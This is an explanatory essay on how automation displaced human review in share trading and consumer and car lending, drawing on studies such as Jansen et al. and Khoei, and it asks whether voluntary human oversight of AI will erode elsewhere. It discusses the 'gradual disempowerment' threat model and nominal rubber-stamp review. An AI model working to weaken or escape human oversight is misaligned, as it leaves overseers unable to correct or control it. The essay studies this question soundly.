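# How far automation in finance predicts the end of voluntary human review in other fields

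## What happened in finance, and what would have to hold for it to happen elsewhere

Human review of automated decisions means a person checks a machine's proposed decision before it takes effect, or can overturn it afterwards. Loan officers do this when they read applications that software has already scored, and engineers do it when they read AI-written code before it goes into use. An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation.

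Organisations keep human reviewers for different reasons, and the reason strongly affects how long they keep them. *Mandated review* is review that a law, regulator or court requires. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Voluntary review* is review that an organisation chooses to do and could lawfully stop. Either can become *nominal review*, in which a person still signs but has too little time, information or incentive to change the result. The interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) include a voluntary case and a mandated one. An interviewee from the energy industry wanted human approval at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. In a defence-surveillance project, national law made a human responsible for lethal decisions, however much confidence people had in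 the system.

When review is voluntary, nothing outside the organisation makes it keep a human reviewer once a machine decides as well or better. Machines reached that point in finance earlier than in most fields.

### Trading floors and loan desks

In the 1980s people handled most trades in American shares. Specialists on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange matched buyers with sellers, and brokers at banks worked large orders by telephone. Electronic venues then offered the same service faster and more cheaply. Investors sent their orders there, and the floor lost most of its business over roughly two decades. Banks replaced many of the traders who executed customers' orders with programs that split up and route them. No statute required investors or banks to automate, but regulation did favour machines. Under Regulation NMS, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in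 2005, people could still trade by hand, but trading venues had to respect a rival's better price only if a computer could trade against it immediately.

Consumer lenders used to have an officer judge each applicant. From the late 1950s, the company Fair, Isaac sold them scorecards, which predict an applicant's chance of default by adding up points for items in their record. It introduced its general-purpose FICO score in 1989. Scorecards let lenders answer applicants in minutes and at a fraction of the cost, and officers mostly stopped judging individual applications for credit cards and small loans. American equal-credit law permitted statistically sound scoring but did not require it.

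People in finance still set score cut-offs and trading limits, handle unusual cases, and negotiate large corporate loans, but they no longer make individual routine decisions. Firms automated those decisions because of competition and pressure to cut costs, without legislators asking them to.

### Two readings of the precedent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest generalisation from cases like these, though it does not study finance in particular and mentions trading algorithms only as one example of choices that people have already delegated. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and judgement. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in nearly every role, the paper says, decision-makers "at all levels" will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will be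 replaced by those who do not. It applies the same argument to review, predicting that companies that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps one large enough to make them uncompetitive.

Several forces add to the pressure. Software can be copied cheaply, while a human expert takes years to train. Employment rules burden firms that hire people but hardly apply to AI. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so a field could run short of capable reviewers before machines outperform them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments face similar pressure from rival states. They add that governments have reasons to automate even without rivals, because AI makes administration cheaper and, unlike human officials, doesn't build a power base of its own.

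This argument is based on incentives and includes no count of organisations that dropped review and prospered, or kept it and failed. It also assumes that keeping a human reviewer puts an organisation at a disadvantage that competitors can exploit, which happened to be true in finance.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change, with people and organisations still in control. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most still used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression. They attribute this mainly to safety, because complicated models fail in ways that testing misses. A tool for detecting sepsis from the health-software company Epic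 looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor had already spotted the problem.

They say their case holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because organisations must still build applications, test them and rearrange work around them. Electric power took about 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. They also expect markets to discourage poorly controlled AI, because it makes too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. Where automation goes wrong, they expect new rules, as when regulators responded to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices, with circuit breakers that halt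 trading. They leave military AI out of the analysis.

Some of this evidence is weaker for this question than it looks. A regression can replace a human decision-maker as thoroughly as a neural network can, and credit scoring did so with little more than addition. Headcounts are also ambiguous. An article in *Prospect* noted in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employed 55% more radiologists than it had nine years earlier, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training them. That counts heavily against his forecast, but a hospital can employ more radiologists while giving them less say over each scan. Slow adoption can also end up nearly complete, as it did with electrification. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *AI is not normal technology*, grants that AI's effects may come gradually at first but denies that this would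 make AI like past technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor nearly agree with Kulveit and colleagues about having a person approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. The two sides disagree about what comes next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring and automatic stops to preserve human control, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, warns that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: a human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop watches and steps in for exceptions, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Finance moved its people from in the loop to over it. Whether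 that counts as keeping control depends on what reviewing each decision protected, since reviewing overall results catches harm to one person late.

### Kept, made nominal, or dropped

An organisation can do one of three things with a person who reviews individual cases. It can keep a reviewer who still changes results often enough to matter, keep the review in name only, or drop the reviewer and let the machine's output take effect by itself.

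Nominal review is the hardest of these to detect from outside, because the reviewer's job title stays the same. Even the override rate is weak evidence, since a reviewer who agrees with the machine 99.9% of the time may not be paying attention, or the machine may be excellent.

Good machines also tend to produce this outcome if nobody intervenes. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which more reliable AI makes it more expensive to get a person to check it properly. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a firm cannot observe effort, so it pays the reviewer for each case that ends up right, and that a careful check takes effort the reviewer values at $2. If the machine errs once in 20 cases, a reviewer who approves everything is still paid 19 times out of 20,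 so checking is worthwhile only if the payment is at least $40. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, the payment must reach $2,000, and the firm owes it on practically every case. Few firms would pay that. Bastani and Cachon expect some to delay adopting the better AI, some to rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, and some to prefer a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. Firms that do none of these may pay for careful review without getting it.

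Fatigue and lost skill also weaken human review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. Users who face repeated approval requests stop reading them closely. Over longer periods, they also lose the practice they would need to step in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from neighbouring fields, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

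### Six conditions

Six features of a field affect whether it keeps voluntary human review. In share trading, nearly all of them favoured dropping it, which is the main reason to be cautious about generalising from share trading to other fields.

A decision has a *clear outcome measure* if people can tell afterwards whether it was right, and would agree about it. For example, a lender can see whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, but a school has no comparable way to tell whether it chose the right history syllabus.

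*Feedback delay* is the time between a decision and reliable evidence of how it turned out. An online shop that lets software rank its products knows by evening whether sales rose, while a mortgage lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default.

*Reversibility* is how easily an organisation can undo a mistake. A card issuer that wrongly blocks a payment can release it after a phone call. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney cannot undo the mistake, and an organisation that risks mistakes like this will want more evidence before it experiments.

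*Exit* is the ability of the people affected, or of those who pay, to go elsewhere. A driver who dislikes one insurer's automated quote can buy from another. Exit speeds the removal of human reviewers if customers want low prices, but protects reviewers if customers want to speak to a person.

*Rivalry* means that competitors gain when an organisation makes worse, slower or more expensive decisions. Two parcel carriers bidding for the same retailer are rivals, while a land registry has no competitors.

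*Weak legitimacy demands* means that people accept a decision as long as it is correct, regardless of who made it or how. People rarely ask who chose a parcel's route, for example, but many readers would object to software awarding a literary prize, even if they liked the winner.

These features differ in importance and in what they do. The outcome measure and the delay before results are known determine whether anyone can tell how much human review helps, and reversibility determines how much harm it could do to find out. Exit and rivalry create pressure to drop review, while demands for legitimacy are the main source of resistance.

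### When dropping review pays

The conditions feed into a comparison that an organisation makes, well or badly, when it considers dropping a reviewer. What follows is plain bookkeeping and not a published model. For an average case, dropping review pays when

c + a > l + h

Here c is the cost saved in wages, delay and management. The term a is the monetary value of the change in accuracy, which is positive if the machine decides better alone than with the reviewer, and negative if the reviewer still catches more errors than they introduce. The term l is the expected legal and legitimacy cost, which is the chance of a lawsuit, a scandal or a loss of public acceptance, times the damage. The term h is the value of human protection against rare shocks, such as a corrupted data feed, or a pandemic that makes last year's income a poor guide to next year's repayments.

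The quantity *a* need not be negative, because a second look can make a decision worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which reports a forecasting tournament about new ventures, warns of an "augmentation trap" in which human oversight may worsen the machine's decisions once the machine outperforms the human baseline. The warning covers evaluation from standardised information and need not apply where the reviewer knows something the machine does not. Reviewers can also adopt the machine's errors instead of catching them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

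The term l can shrink as machines improve. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that once software outperforms human tax specialists, company directors could probably meet their legal duties without human review of its work, just as no one expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator by hand. This is a law professor's forecast, not a court's ruling. The term h can also shrink, because reviewers who seldom intervene lose the skill to do so.

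In an invented example, a lender makes 200,000 loans a year, review costs $10 a loan, and a default costs $5,000. The machine alone would cut defaults by 0.1 percentage points, so a is $5 a loan. A 2% annual chance of a $20 million settlement makes l $2, and a shock once in 20 years in which alert reviewers would save $20 million makes h $5. The benefit of removing the reviewers is then $15 a loan ($10 + $5) and the expected loss is $7 ($2 + $5), so the lender removes them. If the reviewers were instead preventing 0.3 percentage points of defaults, a would be minus $15 and the lender should keep them.

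The lender has to find out which of these worlds it lives in, and so do its rivals if they are to copy it. A gain that one firm enjoys in secret changes one firm. (A cheaper firm may still grow at the others' expense without anybody understanding why, but that takes longer.) The saving c appears in the next payroll. To measure a, the lender must compare error rates with and without review, and the number of cases it needs is roughly

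n = 15.7 p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of cases in each of the two groups, p is the average of their error rates, and d is the difference between those rates that the lender wants to be able to detect, with both p and d as fractions. The product p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies from case to case. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d when it exists (the power). The formula assumes independent cases and random assignment to the groups.

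With defaults near 5%, detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points takes about 83,000 loans in each group, which is less than a year's lending, plus the wait for defaults to appear. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 746,000 loans in each group, or seven and a half years of lending. The number of cases needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-third as large takes nine times as many cases. At the same base rate, a specialist clinic with 300 patients a year would need about 50 years to detect a difference of one percentage point. A busy trading program may collect enough cases in days.

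So organisations see what they save by removing reviewers well before they see how the removal affects results. Where outcomes are rare, slow or disputed, managers know what a reviewer costs but can only guess what the reviewer contributes. That might protect reviewers, since nobody can prove that the machine does better without them. It might equally expose them to budget cuts, which managers can make without that proof. The formula can't be used to predict which will happen, because that depends on whether the organisation expects people to justify keeping reviewers or removing them.

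### What more competitors would do

Competition may push managers to automate more than is good for them, even when they see the consequences clearly. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this for jobs in general. In the model, N identical firms each choose what share α of their tasks to give to AI. Each automated task saves s, the wage w minus the cost of the AI, but integration gets harder as the share rises, at a rate k. Displaced workers are also customers, who spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's goods. They recover a fraction η of their lost wages elsewhere, so each automated task costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales.

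A firm that automates keeps the whole saving, s, but bears only its share of the lost sales, ℓ/N. It therefore chooses α = (s − ℓ/N)/k, while firms acting together would choose (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms. With the paper's illustrative values (AI at 30% of the wage, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3) and k set equal to the wage, firms acting together would automate 35% of tasks. Two rivals would each automate 52.5%, ten rivals 66.5%, and a very large number 70%. Each firm's choice is best for it whatever the others do, so firms would not keep a mutual promise to automate less.

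The baseline model assumes one industry and one period, fixed wages, owners who spend nothing on the industry's goods, and AI that produces exactly as much as a worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that falling wages and spending by owners reduce the excess automation, while more productive AI increases it. The excess occurs only if η is below one. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, η would exceed one and firms would automate too little.

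The model's result depends on lost consumer demand, and the model does not include errors or reviewers, so it applies to human review only by analogy. The analogy requires some other loss that firms share, possibly a loss of trust. If one lender's unreviewed mistake made borrowers suspicious of all lenders, each lender would bear only part of the damage it risked and would drop more review than is best for the industry as a whole. The excess would disappear if borrowers blamed only the lender at fault. Which of these happens probably differs by field, and the model can't be used to predict it.

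### Organisations that live by procedure

Many organisations do not need to make better decisions than their rivals to survive. In the classic statement of this view, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) write that where outsiders can easily evaluate output, a market often develops and efficiency often determines success. Schools, research units and government agencies use uncertain methods and produce things that are hard to appraise. They survive by adopting the structures that society regards as proper, such as licensed staff, recognised programmes and the expected departments. Their funders keep paying almost regardless of results. A large defence contractor may even earn its money by following agreed procedures when the product does not work. Meyer and Rowan contrast a car, which customers can inspect and courts can condemn, with a high school graduate, whom legal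 action cannot so easily discredit.

The article offers theory and illustrations without a dataset, but it fills in the term l. For such an organisation, human review may help make its decisions acceptable, apart from any error the reviewer catches. If it drops an expected element of its structure, it becomes easier to accuse of negligence, and Meyer and Rowan hold that organisations lose legitimacy when they innovate in important structural ways.

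They also describe how organisations avoid the burden of such structures by keeping them formally but loosening their connection to daily work. Companies commission econometric analyses that no one may read or believe, because the analyses reassure investors and excuse managers after a failure. Human review can be treated the same way. An agency that faces a large l, and whose managers think the reviewers no longer improve anything, would find it easier to keep requiring a signature but cut the time spent on review than to keep full review or abolish it. The absence of competitors in such fields may therefore keep reviewers in their posts even when they no longer do much reviewing.

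Ideas of proper procedure also change. The first lender to replace its officers' judgement with a scorecard had to justify doing so, but once scoring had become the prudent way to lend, officers had to justify overriding the score.

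## Car loans: where machines beat human underwriters, and where people stayed

An underwriter decides whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. Most Americans who borrow to buy a car apply at the dealership. The dealer sends the application to several lenders at once, interested lenders reply with bids, and the underwriter seldom meets the borrower. Human review should be easy to drop here because lenders compete for each loan, US law does not require a person to approve it, and the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. Many lenders have dropped human review, but others have kept underwriters for years alongside software that could replace them.

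### A lottery between people and a formula

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which launched automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications, from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states, to either the machine or a human underwriter with equal probability. About 140,000 of them became loans. Lenders normally give people the harder cases, so without random assignment, a comparison of human and machine loans would mostly compare different borrowers.

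Jansen and colleagues describe the machine as a simple regression equation that estimated default risk from facts about the borrower and the loan. Human underwriters followed a guideline that sorted applicants into tiers by credit score, income and similar factors, with one interest rate for everyone in a tier. The lender was therefore comparing a formula with people who applied a coarser version of the same idea and had room for judgement.

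Loans that people approved earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement. Profit here means the present value of what the borrower pays, plus what the lender recovers after a default, minus the amount lent. About 23.5% of the human-approved loans defaulted, compared with 21.9% of the machine's. Most of the borrowers had weak credit, and interest rates averaged about 19%. Rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on the machine's loans, so part of the lender's gain came from charging higher interest.

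Indarte (2021), commenting on the paper *Rise of the Machines* under the same title, reports that the underwriters earned about $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. On a $15,000 loan, an extra 2.7 points of profit is $405, about ten times the fee. So in the inequality c + a > l + h, the saving on wages (c) was small compared with the improvement in results (a). This reverses the usual picture, in which managers automate to cut payroll and hope quality holds up.

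The gain per loan probably overstates the gain to the firm, because a lender that asks for higher rates loses more auctions. Machine loans made up 48.8% of the loans for which Jansen and colleagues had location data. If the lottery split applications exactly in half and the loans were of similar size, the machine funded about 5% fewer loans than the people did, and its total profit was about 5% higher, compared with 10% higher per loan.

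Whether a lender could see this difference in defaults without a research team depends on how many loans it makes. By the sample-size formula, detecting a fall from 23.5% to 21.9% takes roughly 10,800 loans in each group, and this lender had about 70,000. But loans from the same dealer or the same month tend to go bad together. Jansen and colleagues allow for this, and their margin of error is about 1.8 times as wide as it would be if the loans were independent. That raises the requirement to something like 34,000 loans per group. A top-ten lender easily makes that many, but a credit union that makes 3,000 car loans a year would need more than two decades.

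### Why the underwriters did worse

Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations, and they imply different remedies.

One explanation for the machine's advantage is an *agency conflict*, in which the underwriter wants something other than what the lender wants. The lender treated loans above 125% of the car's value as exceptions and required a higher interest rate for them. An underwriter who wants to win the auction has a reason to put a risky borrower just under that line, where a competitive rate is still possible. People funded an unusually large share of the loans just below 125%. Their borrowers there had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than the lottery alone would produce, yet the underwriters undercut the machine's rates by more than usual. On these loans the machine's profit advantage grew from 2.3 percentage points to 7.5. After three years, its advantage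 in defaults was also 8 points larger there than on loans slightly further from the line.

None of this shows that the underwriters were bad at judging risk. Indarte suggested checking whether they beat the machine at maximising their own pay, and they may well have. A lender with this problem could keep its underwriters and change the pay scheme. It would then have to test whether the machine still did better, because the experiment compared the machine only with underwriters on the existing scheme.

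The other explanation is complexity, which Jansen and colleagues measured by how far a model of the lender's earlier loans typically missed when forecasting default for loans of a given kind. The machine's advantage grew with complexity. In the appendix, they divide borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income. Among borrowers with the lowest scores and the heaviest debts, the machine earned 5.3 points more than people did. In the other groups, it earned 1.8 to 4.0 points more. The abstract of the published *Rise of the Machines* describes human and machine performance on simple, low-risk loans as similar. That is true of the simplest loans but understates how general the machine's advantage was.

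This result runs against a common defence of human review, that people should handle the difficult cases. In this market, difficult cases usually involved several risk factors at once, and regressions are good at combining numbers. The underwriter had not met the borrower and so had little to add. Indarte points out that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, in which case the agency conflict explains some of the apparent effect of complexity. She also doubts that the result would carry over to small-business lending, where more of the relevant information is hard to record on a form.

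### The lenders that kept people

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) shows that much of the rest of the industry did not follow within a few years, as one would have expected it to if every lender stood to gain 10% per loan. Khoei uses the reports US regulators require for car loans packaged into securities, which state whether a person or an automated system approved each loan. Automated systems approved 84% of the 4.45 million new-car loans in her main sample, which covers 2018 to 2022.

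Individual firms differed widely from the average. Capital One, Ford Credit and Hyundai Capital relied almost entirely on software. Toyota, Honda, BMW and Ally used both software and human underwriters. Nissan's finance company approved more than half of its loans by hand, while General Motors' finance company, in much the same business, relied far more on automation. Fifth Third Bank used people for every decision. These shares hardly changed in five years.

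At a lender that uses both, software approves clearly strong applications, rejects clearly weak ones and refers the rest to a credit analyst, along with any that have missing or inconsistent data. The analyst does not see everything behind the software's assessment and judges the application afresh. These lenders are therefore giving people ambiguous cases, similar to those where Jansen and colleagues found people weakest. Either the lenders are making an expensive mistake, or their analysts contribute something that the experiment did not measure.

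Khoei lists several ways human analysts may help. They can work with dealers and handle loans bundled with insurance and other extras. They can ask for documents when a stated income looks implausible for the job. They may also help when the economy changes suddenly and past loans become a poor guide to new ones. She tests only the last idea, using the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What happened when the pandemic struck

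Khoei compares borrowers just above and just below credit score cutoffs, which comes close to assigning them at random to automated or human review. At Volkswagen's finance company, the chance of an automated decision jumped by 20 percentage points at a score of 660 and by 24 points at 700. At Nissan's, it jumped by 16 points at 720. A borrower with a score of 721 is much like one with 719, so a difference in defaults between the two sides of a cutoff probably comes from the method of approval. Crossing a cutoff raises the chance of automation but doesn't guarantee it, so her method in effect divides the jump in defaults by the jump in automation. She then compares the results for loans made before the pandemic with those for loans made after it began.

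She finds no significant difference between the two methods before the pandemic, but the automated loans did worse afterwards. To check this on a wider range of borrowers, she also compares fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods. Again, the fully automated lenders' results deteriorated.

| Time since the loan was made | Extra defaults on automated loans near the cutoffs | Average default rate near the cutoffs | Extra defaults at fully automated lenders | Average default rate, all lenders |
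|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 1.2% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% | 1.9 points | 2.9% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% | 2.6 points | 4.7% |

The estimates near the cutoffs are startlingly large but very imprecise. A difference of 14.3 points is more than five times the average default rate among the same loans. Khoei directly observes a difference of well under one percentage point, then divides it by a small jump in automation, which magnifies both the effect and its error. Her reported statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 2.5 to 26 points for the three-year figure. For stable times, the range runs from about 11 points in the machine's favour to 15 points against it, which is too wide to detect a machine advantage of 1.6 points like the one in the lottery. Her result for stable times is therefore compatible with that of Jansen and colleagues,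 and does not show that the two methods were equal.

The comparison between lenders gives more believable estimates of the effect's size, but it relies on about two dozen firms that differ in more than their underwriting. Khoei counts 12 owned by carmakers and 11 others. The deterioration was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores and large loans relative to the car's value. For borrowers with below-median scores, it was 2.6 points larger after only 12 months.

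Khoei infers that human underwriters did better by tightening their terms after the pandemic began, while the software kept lending as before. Near the cutoffs, automated loans became larger than human-approved ones after the pandemic began, both in dollars and relative to the value of the car. Relief programmes had let borrowers postpone payments, which inflated credit scores. An underwriter who followed the news could discount a high score or worry about an applicant who worked in an industry that was cutting jobs. This explanation is plausible, but she observes only the loans, not the underwriters' reasoning.

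The July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* reports that automation did better in stable times and that loan terms did not change significantly after the pandemic shock. The September version includes neither finding. Both versions report that automated loans did relatively worse once the pandemic began, so that conclusion deserves more confidence than the explanation for it.

According to Khoei, the software did not adapt because a model needs new repayment data, which arrive only after months or years. That explains the slow retraining but doesn't fully explain the lack of caution, because a manager can lower the maximum loan-to-value ratio in a program without new data. Over a longer period the gap narrowed, which is consistent with lenders eventually updating their models.

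Lenders could not respond by moving large numbers of applications to human underwriters. Existing underwriters were already busy, and new ones take a long time to train because they must learn the lender's policies and its dealers as well as how to judge credit. The fully automated lenders had no underwriters. Khoei reports a 2.6-percentage-point shift towards manual review, but she builds the regression around the fully automated lenders, which could not have made such a shift, so the figure is hard to interpret.

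### The price of keeping underwriters for emergencies

A lender therefore has to pay for protection against shocks (the term h) in advance, by employing underwriters in the years when it doesn't need them. Suppose that automation lowers defaults by 1.6 points in ordinary times, as at Jansen's lender, and raises them by 2.6 points on loans made during a shock, as in Khoei's comparison of lenders. By this crude calculation, keeping underwriters reduces total defaults only if more than 38% of lending takes place during shocks.

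The real threshold is surely lower, because the two numbers come from very different borrowers and losses in a shock arrive together, when a lender can least afford them. For a lender whose customers have good credit, the machine's advantage in normal times may be close to zero, so even a rare shock could justify keeping some underwriters. But for the lender in the lottery, with nearly a quarter of its loans in default, full human review is hard to justify on these numbers.

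A lender might instead keep sending a random 5% of applications to people. If the loans people handled continued to earn 2.7 points less than the machine's, this would lower profit across all its loans by about 0.14 points. In return, the lender would keep a trained staff and could continue to measure whether the machine still did better. The staff would be too few to take over in a crisis, but they could warn the lender that the model had gone wrong.

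Lenders without reviewers can also limit the damage if they stop lending. Khoei describes work by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz on online small-business lenders in March 2020. Those lenders could not tell how inaccurate their models had become, and they cut lending sharply. This protects the lender's money but denies loans to creditworthy applicants.

### People who work with a model

The lottery compared people with a machine, but most reviewers today see a machine's recommendation before they decide. Human reviewers do better in experiments on that arrangement, within limits.

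An early experiment concerned trade credit, where a supplier lets business customers pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a company whose neural network scored customers and recommended a credit limit for each. They gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider for adjusting the recommendation. Those suppliers' portfolios performed better, but the improvement came only from very opaque customers, meaning private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. Human discretion added no measurable benefit for firms with even a social media account. The model predates 2020, and models can now use many more kinds of information, so fewer customers are probably too obscure for them to assess.

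Where suppliers competed for the same customers, those with the slider took on worse credit risks, but their sales also rose more. Costello and colleagues conclude that people may have been balancing risk against sales, whereas the model predicted only late payment. Car lenders owned by carmakers may face the same trade-off, since they have a reason to approve a marginal loan if it sells a car. An underwriter who looks too generous when judged by loan profit might still be serving the parent company well, though none of these studies measured that.

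A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, automated its lending decisions more fully than any of the American firms. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The firm then brought officers back, with the final say over the AI's recommendations. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for risk by charging more. Competition had also intensified, pushing the firm towards customers about whom the data revealed less. This helped bring officers back, even though competition usually counts as a force against human review.

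Each officer now reads the AI's report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and sets the terms. On 18,490 loans from 2024, officers lent more than the AI recommended (an average of about 162,000 yuan, compared with 127,000), for longer and at lower rates. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, before deducting their salaries, compared with 12,109 for the AI's. Averaged loan by loan, the gain was only 0.2% of the amount lent, and officers did worse than the AI on about 43% of loans.

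The estimate depends on a strong assumption. Nobody observed how the loans would have performed on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been equally likely to default on a smaller loan at a higher rate. This firm recovers nearly all the money it lends, partly through forceful debt collection, so a bigger loan almost automatically earns more. Some of the officers' apparent skill may therefore be a willingness to lend more than the AI advised.

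The variation between loans is more informative than the average. Officers added more when their notes recorded things such as a family's support or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the busiest hours. In July 2024 the firm began to include the quality of approved loans explicitly in its evaluations of officers. Conflicts of interest then did less harm, which supports the view that changing incentives can partly fix the first of Jansen's two problems. However, fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm. Language models can now read the officers' notes, so some of what officers contribute today could become an input to the next model.

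Good overrides also seem to be few. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with an already accurate algorithm. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the gains came from a small number of cases in which the algorithm's stated reasons did not fit together. Evaluators who could see those reasons did not override much more often, but they chose better cases to override. They reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations.

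Customers can also be a reason to keep people, whatever the effect on accuracy. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested investment advice at a large German savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over the AI's advice did not lower its quality, and customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's alone, seemingly because of emotional trust rather than a belief that the advice was better. Car lenders get little of this benefit, because the buyer deals with the dealership and never sees the underwriter.

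### How clean the measurements are

Success in car lending can be measured fairly clearly but not quickly, even though people often explain automation in finance by saying that money provides a clear and quick measure. Among loans near the 125% line, Jansen and colleagues found that 3.5% had defaulted after one year, 12.1% after two and 21.3% after three. The machine's extra advantage just below that line was not statistically detectable at 12 or 18 months, only at 24.

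The main profit figure is partly a forecast. Of the 141,000 loans, only about 19,000 had reached the end of their original term when the data stopped. For loans still running, Jansen and colleagues estimated future payments with a default model trained on the lender's older loans. The model was moderately good at ranking borrowers by risk (0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the loans that had reached full term, the machine's advantage was 2.5 points, close to the overall figure, so the forecast probably does not explain the result.

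Lenders also learn about repayment only from the loans they make. In the lottery, about 93% of applications never became loans, because this lender declined them, another lender won the auction or the buyer dropped out. Nobody can observe whether the declined applicants would have repaid. This problem, known as selective labels, is even more serious when judges decide on bail. The lottery allows a fair comparison of two ways of building a loan portfolio, but it can't show how many good borrowers each method turned away. The Chinese lender had no records of the people it rejected, because privacy law stopped it from keeping their files.

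The evidence is weakest on rare shocks. Khoei's data cover millions of loans but only one pandemic, and the number of shocks matters far more than the number of loans for estimating the value of protection against them. The pandemic was also unusual because government payments kept many borrowers from defaulting. A recession without such relief might expose different weaknesses, possibly in the human underwriters.

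The machine's loans were better for the lender partly because borrowers paid more for them, so a regulator concerned with the cost of credit might judge the experiment differently.

### What car lending itself predicts

Car lending had more of the conditions for dropping human review than most fields do, but the outcome was still mixed. Between five and nine years after one large lender began an experiment in which the machine did better, people were approving about one in six of the new-car loans in Khoei's data. The delay may have been partly because other lenders didn't know the results. *Rise of the Machines* did not appear even as a working paper until 2020, and smaller firms could not have run the test themselves. Publication will not necessarily persuade the remaining lenders to drop human review, because the machine's advantage was largest among high-risk borrowers, and a carmaker's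 finance company with safer customers has less to gain.

Lenders will most likely continue to fully automate standard applications, especially where the underwriter sees only the same file as the machine and earns money by closing deals. Underwriters should last longer where they can gather facts that are not in the file, as the Chinese loan officers do, or where the lender profits from something besides the loan. Even there, they will probably handle fewer and fewer referred cases, and lenders will be tempted to give them less time per case.

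The forecast is most uncertain for the underwriters whom lenders keep as protection against shocks. Lenders pay their wages every year, but the evidence for their value comes from a single episode and from estimates with wide margins of error. If fully automated lenders do as well in the next recession as lenders with underwriters, perhaps because they have learned to tighten their software's approval rules by hand, the lenders with underwriters will find the expense hard to justify. If the automated lenders do badly again, some may start hiring underwriters, but too late to help with the loans they have already made.

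## Software: companies that are giving up human code review

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it goes into use. The author submits a *pull request*, which shows the lines they want to add, change or delete. Colleagues comment, the author revises, and once somebody approves, the author *merges* the change into the team's shared code. Reviewers look for mistakes, and they also learn how the program is changing, which helps when the author is away or has left the company.

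Companies have other safeguards too. Automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, and a failed test usually blocks the merge. After the merge, a company can give the change to a small share of users first, or put it behind a *flag*, a switch that turns new code on and off. If something still breaks, engineers *revert* the change or *roll back* the program to its last working version.

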